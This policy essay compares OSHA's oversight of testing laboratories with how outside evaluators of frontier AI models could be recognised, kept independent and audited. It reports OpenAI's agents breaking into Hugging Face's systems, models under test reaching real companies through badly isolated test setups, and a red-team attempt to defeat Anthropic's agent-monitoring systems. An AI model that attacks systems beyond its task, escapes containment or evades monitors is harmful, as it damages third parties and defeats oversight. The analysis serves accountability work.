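### Finding faults and fixing them

OSHA doesn't let a laboratory redesign a product that has failed a test. A laboratory that offers consulting, design or research must also keep those services separate from its testing and have a written procedure for doing so.

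AI evaluators can work within these rules. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before a release. The evaluator can do the testing and leave the fixes to the developer. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Reporting them did not amount to redesigning the systems, just as a lab doesn't redesign a product by telling the manufacturer that its insulation failed. If METR had then written a better monitoring system and tested it, it would have been judging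 its own work.

Goodfire, which develops tools for analyzing what happens inside a model, would fail the test for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose it in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment." ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire will be helping to build them, so an agency shouldn't accept it as an independent tester of the models it helped to fix.

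METR's advice on safety policies is harder to judge. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show that their models are becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it was still helping companies develop these policies. It also evaluates developers' models before release, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing general criteria is probably fine, since OSHA lets UL test products against standards that UL wrote. Advising one developer on its own policy looks more like consulting, and OSHA's separation rule would require METR to keep that advice separate from its evaluation of the developer's models.

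### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, the three investigators initially got two days on site, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

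On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access."

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access Anthropic is developing. METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

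OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the AI research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in news reports, are tighter than METR's with Anthropic.

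| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of employees, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
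| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

The detail about Anthropic's employees comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

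Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to people outside the approved list. This access is still much less than Altman promised, though no law required OpenAI to let anyone in.

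Employees may be afraid to talk even when the terms allow it. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make them of little use to an evaluator.

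### Whether closer access weakens independence

Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may come to like the people there and share their assumptions. They also need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

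OSHA's 1999 policy concentrated on money, ownership and outside positions, so it would hardly have covered desks and laptops. Under the 2019 policy, an evaluator would have to list familiarity and the need for continued access as risks. It could rotate its staff and have colleagues who never visit the developer review the findings.

Limited access, information and time can also make evaluations less rigorous, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator with little access has to take more of the developer's claims on trust, which makes it less independent. On balance, closer access probably makes an evaluator more independent, as long as the developer cannot block publication or end the visit early. METR's terms at Anthropic protect publication but SecureBio's don't, so an agency shouldn't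 rely on SecureBio's review as an independent result.

Publication matters more for AI than for electrical equipment. A laboratory can keep quiet about a power supply that fails its tests, because the product won't get a mark and the factory owner will know not to buy it. But a developer that suppresses a bad evaluation can release the model anyway, and nobody outside will know about the result. Stating whether any missing information mattered is a good practice. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

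### The case against a strict rule

The main argument against copying OSHA's older policy is that it would leave few competent evaluators. A rule against fees, free tokens, shared investors and former employees would exclude nearly everyone discussed here, including METR. Many of the people who best know how to test frontier models learned by working for a developer. An agency that rejected them might end up with evaluators who have no conflicts of interest but miss most of the important problems.

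This is a good argument against banning every tie, but some bans would cost very little. METR has shown that an evaluator can refuse developers' money, and a chief scientist can usually sell her shares or work on other companies' models. Anthropic itself seems to agree about shares. It expects its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. (The second part is awkward for a company that pays Accenture.)

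For ties that are harder to remove, an agency could impose conditions, as OSHA did with Curtis-Straus. It could, for instance, recognize Faculty but not for testing Anthropic's models. This would work less well than it does for electrical equipment, because a laboratory that gives up one manufacturer has thousands of others to work for, while an evaluator has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. Faculty might also have a motive to judge Anthropic's competitors harshly, so the agency would need to review its negative findings about them as well.

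Another option is pooled funding. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund that hired evaluators, the fund would have $100 million a year for testing, and no evaluator would bill the company it was testing. Anthropic has said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could threaten to leave the fund after a bad report.

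Pooled funding doesn't help much if developers still choose their evaluators, because a lenient evaluator would keep getting work. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. A more direct solution is for an agency to assign an evaluator from those it recognizes for the risk in question. The developer could object for a specific reason, such as poor security or a tie to a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

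OSHA lets manufacturers choose their laboratories, and this works tolerably well because every laboratory has to apply the same published standard. AI evaluators have far more discretion, so it matters more who picks them. Having the agency assign evaluators would also solve the hypothetical evaluator's biggest problem, since its largest client could no longer take its $4 million elsewhere. The agency would still need legal power to make developers provide enough access. Otherwise, a developer could limit an evaluator it disliked to two days of access and interviews with an approved list of people.

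## Checking products after they are approved

When an NRTL lets a manufacturer put its mark on a power supply, it vouches for thousands of units that it will never test. The samples it tested may have had good insulation, but the manufacturer could later switch to a cheaper supplier or let a machine drift out of adjustment. The laboratory therefore has to keep checking production for as long as the manufacturer uses the mark.

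### The mark and the contract behind it

Under its 2019 manual, OSHA recognizes a laboratory only after the laboratory has registered its mark as a certification mark with the US Patent and Trademark Office. The manufacturer must put the mark on every unit, or on the smallest package if the unit has no room. The laboratory keeps a directory of the products it has certified and watches advertisements and catalogues for misleading uses of its mark.

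The laboratory's authority over the factory comes from a contract. The manufacturer agrees to build the power supply to the same specifications as the approved sample, to control the release of any units it has changed, and to let inspectors in without notice. It also agrees to open its production records and to let the laboratory take samples from the production line or stock.

The laboratory must also have procedures or customer agreements for removing marks, reworking faulty units and starting a recall. It has no authority to order a recall, but a manufacturer can agree to one by contract.

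### What happens on a factory visit

After the samples pass, the laboratory visits the factory before any certified units reach customers. It can skip this first visit if it already inspects the factory, but it must record that decision. The inspector checks whether the manufacturer can trace each batch, set aside faulty units, control incoming parts and tell the laboratory about changes that might affect safety. Quality-control staff must also be adequately separate from production staff.

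OSHA then requires the laboratory to visit a factory at least four times a year if its products are for hazardous locations, such as places where gas or dust could explode, or if the laboratory suspects that the manufacturer is making faulty products or misusing the mark. Other factories need at least two visits a year, provided the manufacturer has shown that its quality controls work. Visits must be unannounced, except when production is seasonal or the laboratory has had no production to inspect for more than a year.

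On a visit, the inspector compares a unit with a document describing the certified design. She also confirms that the factory uses accepted components, performs the required production tests and calibrates its equipment. At least every two years, the laboratory must also examine a sample of each product by hand, unless the factory has made none in that time. One sample can represent a family of similar products.

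A hands-on inspection usually involves less than repeating the original tests. OSHA's 1999 manual listed choosing samples for "countercheck testing, if appropriate" among the activities inspections should cover. OSHA left this out of the equivalent list in 2019, although contracts must still allow sampling. An inspector would probably spot a capacitor from the wrong supplier but could miss one with the right label and poor materials inside.

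Two one-day visits cover less than 1 percent of a factory's roughly 250 working days a year. The visits are useful mainly because the inspector tests the factory's own controls, and because a manufacturer that doesn't know when the inspector will arrive has to keep those controls working.

### Beyond the factory

The regulation also requires field inspections, in which the laboratory checks marked products outside the factory to see whether their makers are using the mark properly. OSHA lets each laboratory decide where and how often to do them. In a 2014 notice, OSHA said it was considering dropping field inspections and letting laboratories set the frequency of factory visits according to risk. It has kept both field inspections and the minimum number of factory visits.

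A laboratory must tell OSHA immediately if it suspends or withdraws a certification because of a safety hazard, or if it learns of a safety recall of a product it certified for the US market. But if an inspector finds a dangerous fault and the manufacturer fixes it before the laboratory suspends the certification, OSHA may never hear about it.

### How laboratories received the 2019 rules

The 1999 manual required laboratories to visit unannounced, or with minimal notice, only "when appropriate." FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) called the stricter rule on unannounced visits one of the most notable changes in the new manual. FM Approvals had always scheduled visits with its customers "for courtesy and logistical reasons." It planned to make unannounced visits only for products within OSHA's program, and asked OSHA for three more months.

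*Directive Transition Memo* (Jillings, 2019) gave existing laboratories until October 1, 2020 to comply with the manual. OSHA later moved the deadline to 2021 and then to October 1, 2022, which *Further Extension of Some Deadlines to Comply* (Frederick, 2022) confirmed. Until that date, OSHA's auditors recorded failures to meet the new requirements as observations or long-term corrections, which laboratories did not have to fix right away.

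The pandemic also interrupted visits of any kind. OSHA's *Temporary Revision to Policy Impacting Factory Surveillance for Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2020) let laboratories inspect factories remotely, even for the first visit, by reviewing documents or watching live video. OSHA feared that travel restrictions would otherwise stop laboratories from certifying equipment needed in the emergency. FM Approvals' *Unannounced audits delayed by pandemic* (2021) reported that most of its customers had embraced remote audits, which is unsurprising because a manufacturer that holds the camera can choose what the inspector sees.

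*Recission of Temporary Policies* (Frederick, 2023) ended remote factory visits in early August 2023, nearly four years after the manual took effect. Laboratories had up to five more months to make in-person visits to the factories they had inspected remotely.

OSHA also held off enforcing another change. The 2019 manual required manufacturers to show the test standard, or a code for it, next to the laboratory's mark. Sweatt (2020), in *Revisions to Policy Impacting Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories Regarding Markings*, reported complaints that this could be extremely costly because manufacturers would have to alter molds, printing screens and label stock. She told laboratories to follow the rule but said that OSHA would not, for the time being, cite them for breaking this part of it. OSHA's online list of program memos, which includes some since withdrawn, shows no later memo on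 markings. A factory owner may therefore see a laboratory's mark on a power supply but be unable to tell which standard the laboratory used.

### Counterfeit marks

Factory visits can't stop counterfeiters, who have no contract with the laboratory and don't tell it where their factories are. Customs officers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, seized 1,072 rechargeable batteries with a counterfeit UL trademark, according to FreightWaves' *US Customs officials seize shipment of counterfeit batteries*. The government's anti-counterfeiting program has found circuit breakers that fail to trip and extension cords that overheat, according to the IPR Center's *Operation Surge Protector*.

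In May 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, announced a campaign against counterfeit safety labels. The Washington Times (2026) noted that federal law already prohibits importing or selling consumer products with such labels. Genuine laboratories can cause similar harm. CPSC's *US Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels* says the agency withdrew accreditation from four laboratories in China earlier that year after finding unreliable and falsified test results.

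These cases mostly involve consumer goods and don't show how many marks in American workplaces are counterfeit. But they show a weakness in OSHA's approach, because a good copy can fool an inspector who looks only for a mark. Checking the laboratory's directory would help, unless the counterfeiter had also copied the model number of a certified product.

In 1999, OSHA told laboratories to visit a factory at least four times a year if counterfeit or false labels were common in its region and the manufacturer might not be able to control its own labels. OSHA dropped this requirement in 2019, but laboratories still have to make four visits a year if they suspect that a particular manufacturer is misusing the mark.

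### Identical copies of a changing product

A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The weights can be copied exactly, so an evaluator doesn't need to worry about a badly made unit. It can confirm that two copies match by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. If even one number differed between the copies, their hashes would almost certainly differ too.

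But customers use more than the weights. The developer adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. It may also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and offer some customers more access than others. The developer can change any of these overnight for every customer at once, whereas a power supply manufacturer can't rewire the units it has already sold.

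Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as the same model with different safeguards. Suppose an evaluator tests Mythos 5.1 and finds that it can break into a well-defended network. If the weights really are the same, the finding also applies to Fable 5.1, which could probably break in too if its safeguards failed. But testing how often Fable 5.1 refuses to help with an attack doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 refuses.

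The danger is greatest when an evaluator tests only the more restricted product. If the safeguards block most of the tasks, the model will get a low score that looks like a lack of ability. A developer could remove the safeguards for selected customers and cite the same score, although the evaluator never measured what those customers can do with the model.

An evaluator's report should therefore identify the weights by their hash and list the safeguards, system prompt, tools and level of access it tested. For a pair like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an evaluator could test the underlying capabilities once, with as few safeguards as possible, and then test each product's safeguards separately. The evaluator should compare the hashes itself rather than rely on the developer's word that the two products share a model.

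### When to test again

OSHA's program has long had to deal with changes to approved products. Under a policy described in the 1999 manual, a laboratory could let a manufacturer make minor modifications without recertification if both met certain criteria. An AI agency would need a similar rule, because developers change their products too often for an evaluator to repeat every test each time. The retest could depend on the type of change:

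| Change | What the evaluator should retest |
|---|---|
| New weights, including from further training | Capabilities, behavior and safeguards |
| New tools, or more computing power per task | Capabilities that the change could increase |
| New system prompt | A sample of the behavior and refusal tests |
| Removed, weakened or replaced safeguard | That safeguard, and any others that depend on it |
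| Access for a new group of customers | Safeguards against misuse by that group |

The developer would have to notify the evaluator before making any of these changes, much as a manufacturer has to notify its laboratory. For an urgent repair, such as blocking a newly discovered attack, it could notify the evaluator afterward. The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a change is minor. Small changes to a system prompt could add up to a large one, so the evaluator should also repeat its main tests at fixed intervals.

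### Surprise tests of the live service

The nearest equivalent of an unannounced factory visit would be a test of the service that customers use. The evaluator would open ordinary accounts and send the same kinds of requests that it used in its original evaluation. It would not tell the developer which accounts it had opened, because a developer that recognized them could give them a safer version than everyone else gets.

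If the safeguards failed on 1 percent of dangerous requests, an evaluator that sent 300 independent requests would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If they failed on only 0.1 percent, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, so finding no failures would not mean much. But requests cost much less than flights to a factory, so an evaluator could run such a test every week instead of two or four times a year.

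The developer would have to agree to the tests in advance, as a manufacturer does in its contract, because the developer's terms of service may prohibit the test requests. The developer's monitoring systems might also close the test accounts, which the evaluator should record as a good sign.

A surprise test can't show which weights the developer is running. To check that, the evaluator would need to visit and compare hashes, review a log of changes to the safeguards, and ask staff about any changes missing from it. METR's team at Anthropic seems well placed to do this. None of this would work for a model with published weights, because anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards and run it where no evaluator will see it.

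### Use inside the company and reports of danger

OSHA's first factory visit takes place before customers receive the product, which is early enough for a power supply stored in a warehouse. A frontier model can do damage before its release, because developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them, so a check at public release could come too late. An evaluator should examine a model before the developer gives it broad access to company systems. METR did this kind of check when it tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring systems, though no law required it.

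Some laws and agreements cover parts of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A new tool or system prompt might not count as a substantial modification. Large developers must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

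The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is closer to a system of retest triggers. Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because of new tools, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They also agree to give outside evaluators access to models already on the market. Neither the act nor the code requires developers to accept surprise tests by outsiders.

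An AI evaluator should have its own duty to report hazards, but OSHA's rule wouldn't suit AI evaluation well. That rule applies when a laboratory suspends a certification or learns of a recall, and an evaluator that only measures capabilities has no certification to suspend. An agency could instead require a report whenever an evaluator finds a hazard, such as a way around a model's safeguards that gives serious help with a cyberattack. The report should go to the agency and the developer first, because publishing the method would help attackers. A developer can fix a model on its own servers within hours, much faster than a manufacturer can recall a power supply.

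### What a mark would tell a buyer

A hospital choosing an AI model might see a recognized evaluator's mark on a developer's website. The mark could show that a competent outsider tested a particular version on a particular date, but not that the model is safe, because nobody has agreed on pass-fail criteria for most dangerous capabilities. A test for hacking ability also would not show whether the model gives good advice about drug doses, though a busy buyer might easily assume it did.

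The hospital may also buy the model as part of another company's product, with a different system prompt and access to patient records. Under OSHA's program, when a certified component goes into a larger product, the laboratory certifying that product must confirm that the product's design stays within every limit on the component's certification. An evaluator could likewise state the conditions under which its findings hold, such as "no access to outside networks," and a company that broke one of them should lose the right to show the mark.

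A government logo next to the mark would mislead people even more. OSHA refused a request to show its logo beside the marks of the laboratories UL and CSA because this would make it appear that the agency approved or endorsed the product. A mark for AI should name the evaluator and avoid words such as "safe" or "government approved."

Copying an image from a website is also easier than counterfeiting a battery label. The mark should therefore link to a public record on the evaluator's or agency's own site that lists the version and safeguards tested, the date, the main findings and any changes since. OSHA allows machine-readable codes only in addition to printed markings, because a factory owner must be able to read the label on the power supply. The hospital is already online, so it can check a live record. The evaluator can also mark its findings as out of date on the day the developer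 changes the model.

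## Audits, restrictions and loss of recognition

OSHA checks laboratories less often than laboratories check factories. Under its 2019 manual, OSHA assesses every NRTL and its recognized sites at least once every two years, while laboratories visit factories that make certified power supplies at least twice a year. In 2007, OSHA wrote that it typically audited laboratories once a year. It may have chosen the two-year interval because that was all its small staff could manage.

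### How OSHA keeps watch

An assessment after recognition works much like the visit before recognition, and the laboratory normally has the same 90 days to correct any problems and send evidence. OSHA can allow less time if a problem, such as a faulty insulation test, endangers the laboratory's staff or the people who use the products it certifies.

OSHA can replace a visit with an electronic assessment, so the two-year rule doesn't guarantee an on-site assessment. The director of the office that runs the program can order an unscheduled assessment, for example if a laboratory may have committed a serious violation. Assessors can also examine an outside organization that does testing for the laboratory.

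A laboratory that finds a fault in its own equipment must review the earlier tests that used it. If an engineer discovers in June that a voltmeter reads low, and the meter was last shown to be accurate in January, the laboratory must identify every product it tested with that meter since January, work out whether the error affected the results, and retest any product whose results were affected.

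Anyone can complain to OSHA about a laboratory or a product it has certified, but under the manual they are supposed to complain to the laboratory first. That makes sense for a manufacturer unhappy about a slow report, but much less for an engineer who suspects the laboratory of inventing results, because she would be warning the people she suspects. If the complaint reaches OSHA and seems potentially valid, the agency asks the laboratory for a written response and assesses the laboratory if the response is inadequate or never arrives. OSHA keeps the complainant's name and how it resolved the complaint confidential as far as the law allows, so buyers may never learn that a complaint was justified.

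OSHA has more leverage when a laboratory wants to renew its recognition or expand its scope. It then considers whether the laboratory has corrected every problem assessors found and resolved any significant complaints. It also considers whether the laboratory has significantly or consistently violated the terms of its recognition in the previous 24 months.

OSHA was using this leverage long before the 2019 manual. Intertek applied in February 2001 to add test standards and a site in Lexington, Kentucky. Assessors visited the site that October and recommended approval, but OSHA held up the application until October 2002, when Intertek resolved problems that auditors had found at its other sites. OSHA imposed no formal sanction, but Intertek had to wait an extra year to certify products at the new site.

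The agency can also attach conditions to a laboratory's recognition, as it did with Curtis-Straus, and remove them later. OSHA's *Wyle Laboratories, Inc., Request for Change of Recognition* (1998) announced one such change after the laboratory asked OSHA to lift a restriction.

### How OSHA revokes recognition

Appendix A to the regulation, as the eCFR gives it, allows the Assistant Secretary to revoke a laboratory's recognition on any of three grounds:

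1. The laboratory no longer substantially meets the requirements for recognition.
2. It has not reasonably performed the testing that its recognition covers.
3. It has materially misrepresented itself in an application, or has misrepresented the scope or conditions of its recognition.

Any interested person, including a competitor, can supply the information that starts the process of revoking a laboratory's recognition. OSHA must first tell the laboratory in writing what is wrong and give it a reasonable time to rebut the allegations or correct the problems. If the laboratory does neither, OSHA proposes the revocation in writing. The revocation takes effect after 60 days unless the laboratory proves that it has corrected the problems or asks for a hearing.

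An administrative law judge from the Department of Labor conducts the hearing, and OSHA has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Either side can object to the judge's decision within 20 days, in which case the Assistant Secretary makes the final decision. The laboratory keeps its recognition until then.

At renewal, by contrast, the laboratory has to prove it deserves recognition. OSHA therefore has an easier case if it waits for a renewal application and denies it, as it did with Electro-Test. But that denial took more than eight years, and Electro-Test stayed recognized throughout.

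A laboratory can also lose its recognition for not paying for an audit. OSHA begins preparing a public notice that it plans to revoke recognition once the payment is 30 days overdue, or sooner if the laboratory refuses to pay.

The Assistant Secretary can revoke recognition in whole or in part. If a laboratory tested power supplies well but fire extinguishers badly, it could lose recognition for the fire extinguisher standards and keep the rest. But Appendix A does not provide for emergency suspension. Even if OSHA believed that a laboratory was approving power supplies that could kill someone, it would have to give the laboratory a chance to respond and then wait another 60 days.

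The regulation lets OSHA propose revoking a laboratory's recognition without telling the public. In the 2019 manual, however, OSHA commits to announcing proposed revocations in the Federal Register, which gives employers and manufacturers some warning.

Once a laboratory leaves the program, OSHA stops accepting certifications that the laboratory makes on or after its last day. An archived OSHA page explains that another NRTL can take over responsibility for the products if they fall within its scope, for instance after buying the laboratory or the rights to its mark. The cut-off date spares employers from replacing everything the laboratory ever approved. But if OSHA revokes recognition because of poor testing, the testing was presumably poor before that date too. OSHA should at least require a review of the laboratory's recent certifications, just as laboratories must review the products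 they tested with a faulty voltmeter.

### The case of Applied Research Laboratories

OSHA recognized Applied Research Laboratories (ARL) on November 21, 1997, for five years. As a condition, OSHA required access to ARL's facility and records to check whether the laboratory was complying.

ARL applied to expand its scope and in July 1998 cut its request to 47 test standards. OSHA set the request aside because an audit had found discrepancies. ARL responded in March 1999, and in September OSHA's staff accepted that it had resolved them. At this stage the system worked as OSHA intended, since ARL had to fix its problems before it could expand its scope.

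OSHA's *Applied Research Laboratories, Inc.; Revocation of Recognition* (2008) announced that the laboratory (ARL) had lost its recognition on January 28, 2008, after more than ten years in the program. OSHA had found deficiencies in ARL's testing and certification operations that ARL had not adequately corrected. ARL did not ask for a hearing.

OSHA did not say what the deficiencies were, so a factory owner with ARL's mark on his heaters could not tell from the notice whether the laboratory had passed dangerous equipment or had only kept poor records of good tests. OSHA also did not publish the notice until February 22, which was 25 days after the revocation took effect. In the meantime, an employer who relied on the Federal Register could have bought equipment that OSHA would not accept.

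The notice also omits how long the case took. Because a revocation takes effect 60 days after OSHA proposes it, OSHA must have written to ARL by about November 29, 2007. It would have notified the laboratory of the deficiencies before that, and may have known about them for months or years.

ARL, by then called Applied Research Laboratories of South Florida, applied for recognition again in March 2014. OSHA's assessors visited it in 2015, 2016 and 2017. OSHA's preliminary finding, *Applied Research Laboratories of South Florida, LLC* (2018), reported that they had found non-conformances in the laboratory's capability, control procedures and handling of reports and complaints. ARL corrected them, and OSHA's final notice of the same name (2018) recognized the laboratory again on April 25, 2018, but only for two test standards, one for heating and cooling equipment and one for electric duct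 heaters.

In response to its 2015 visit, OSHA also required ARL to accept more frequent assessments and send periodic lists of the products it certified. ARL had also been listing products under its own name, outside OSHA's program. It had to test those products again, or thoroughly review its earlier results, before it could certify them as an NRTL.

These conditions were sensible for a laboratory with ARL's history, but the final notice calls the application one for "initial recognition" and doesn't mention that history, including the revocation. Nobody commented on the proposal, and a reader who didn't already know what happened in 2008 would have had little reason to. In April 2023, ARL told OSHA that it was closing its business, and its recognition ended on July 31.

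### How often laboratories lose recognition

A December 2025 copy of OSHA's list of former NRTLs shows eight departures by seven organizations, since ARL left twice. PolicyRisk's *German Lab Quits U.S. Testing Status, Hands Off to U.S. Arm* reports a ninth, which took effect in March 2026.

| Year | Laboratory | How recognition ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American Gas Association | Voluntary, after another laboratory, CSA, acquired its sites |
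| 2003 | Detroit Testing Lab | Voluntary |
| 2008 | Entela | Voluntary, after Intertek's parent company acquired it |
| 2008 | Applied Research Laboratories | Revocation |
| 2008 | Electro-Test | Denial of renewal |
| 2011 | Wyle Laboratories | Revocation |
| 2012 | National Technical Systems | Expiration |
| 2023 | Applied Research Laboratories | Voluntary, on closing its business |
| 2026 | TÜV SÜD Product Services | Voluntary, with its certifications transferred to TÜV SÜD America |

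OSHA has forced three laboratories out of the program, two by revoking their recognition and one by refusing to renew it. Five others left voluntarily, at least three of them after a takeover or a reorganization within a corporate group.

Wyle Laboratories had been in the program since 1994 and lost its recognition five years after OSHA published a notice of its renewal application, *Wyle Laboratories, Inc.; Application for Renewal of Recognition* (2006). OSHA's *Wyle Laboratories, Inc.; Revocation of Recognition* (2011) says that the laboratory failed to correct deficiencies in its testing and certification and did not ask for a hearing. As in ARL's case, OSHA did not describe the deficiencies, and it published the notice after the revocation had taken effect, 15 days late for Wyle.

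The list covers only laboratories that left the program entirely. Examples of partial revocation are hard to find, but some laboratories voluntarily give up parts of their recognition. OSHA's *Communication Certification Laboratory, Application for Renewal and Expansion of Recognition* also announced that Electro-Test, under its later name, and other laboratories were withdrawing individual sites. In February 2026, OSHA announced deletions of withdrawn standards that also narrowed some laboratories' scopes. These weren't sanctions, because OSHA deletes a withdrawn standard from the scope of every laboratory that holds it.

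### Good laboratories or a reluctant agency

OSHA has revoked recognition only twice in almost four decades. If the program has averaged about 15 laboratories since 1989, which fits the published counts, that is roughly one revocation for every 280 years of laboratory operation.

One explanation is that most laboratories comply. They have to prove their competence before OSHA recognizes them, and a laboratory that lost its recognition would lose every customer who needs an NRTL's mark. OSHA's procedure also gives a laboratory several chances to correct a problem before revocation, so OSHA should expect few revocations if its audits work. ARL and Wyle lost their recognition because they did not fix the problems OSHA had found.

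The other explanation is that OSHA avoids sanctions. Revocation takes staff time, inconveniences manufacturers and employers who have done nothing wrong, and requires OSHA to prove its case if the laboratory asks for a hearing. OSHA's slow handling of Electro-Test and Curtis-Straus fits this explanation. According to the December 2025 list, OSHA last revoked a laboratory's recognition in August 2011.

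Neither explanation accounts for problems that OSHA never found. In 2012, GAO found that OSHA's staff were missing many audits, and OSHA would not find violations at a laboratory it didn't visit, however strictly it treated the ones it found. The low count is therefore weak evidence of good compliance, at least for the years before OSHA improved its staffing.

OSHA could make its count of revocations much more informative by also publishing how many audits it completes each year, how many serious problems it finds and how long laboratories take to fix them. Ten revocations after 20 audits would suggest a bad group of laboratories, while none after 500 would be reassuring. Without the number of audits, readers can't tell whether a lack of revocations means that laboratories met the requirements or that OSHA rarely checked them.

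The most convincing evidence in OSHA's favor is its use of milder measures. It delayed applications from ARL and Intertek until they had fixed their problems, and it allowed ARL back only under closer supervision. These measures probably do more to keep laboratories compliant than the remote threat of revocation. But they work best on laboratories that want to grow, because those content with their current scope have much less to lose.

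### AI tests that reached real companies

In 2026, misconfigured tests let AI models under evaluation reach real companies' systems. Meta and Google attributed some of these incidents to tests with Irregular, a commercial evaluator.

A test of hacking ability normally gives a model attack tools and a target. The target should be a group of computers built for the test, with no route to any other network. If someone leaves a route open or enters the wrong address, the model can attack a real company while following its instructions exactly. An evaluator that is excellent at measuring models' abilities may still be careless about isolating its tests.

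An agency shouldn't treat the attribution as a finding, because it came from the developers. Developers and evaluators each have a reason to blame the other, and the developer may have approved the setup or supplied part of it. An agency would need records from both. It would also need authority over developers as well as evaluators, because some tests involve no outside evaluator. OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the power to revoke an evaluator's recognition would not have helped.

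OSHA's rules don't cover this kind of accident well. The manual requires a laboratory's technical staff to know the hazards of safety testing, but the laboratory's duty to report hazards applies to the products it has certified. A power supply that catches fire during a test may burn down the laboratory but can't damage a company in another country.

An agency that recognized AI evaluators should require them to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours of discovering it. The first report need only name the model and the evaluation, list the outside systems the model reached, and confirm that the evaluator had cut off the connection. The evaluator should tell the affected company at the same time, since it may have to change its passwords or look for code the model left behind. A full explanation could follow within a month.

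Evaluators may hide accidents if reporting them leads directly to punishment. The agency could promise not to revoke recognition over a single honest mistake that the evaluator reported on time and corrected, and make concealment a separate ground for revocation. OSHA's third ground for revocation wouldn't clearly cover concealment, because it concerns a laboratory's statements about itself in applications and about its recognition.

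The affected company should also be able to complain directly to the agency. OSHA's advice to go to the laboratory first makes no sense for a company that has just found an intruder on its network and may not know which evaluator or developer is responsible.

### What an unscheduled assessment could find

An agency with a power like OSHA's could send assessors within days of a report. They would read the network settings, find out who approved them and check the records of what the model did. They could do much of this remotely because the evidence is digital. However, the evaluator controls that evidence, so the agency should require the evaluator to send a copy of its connection records to a separate system that the evaluator's staff cannot edit.

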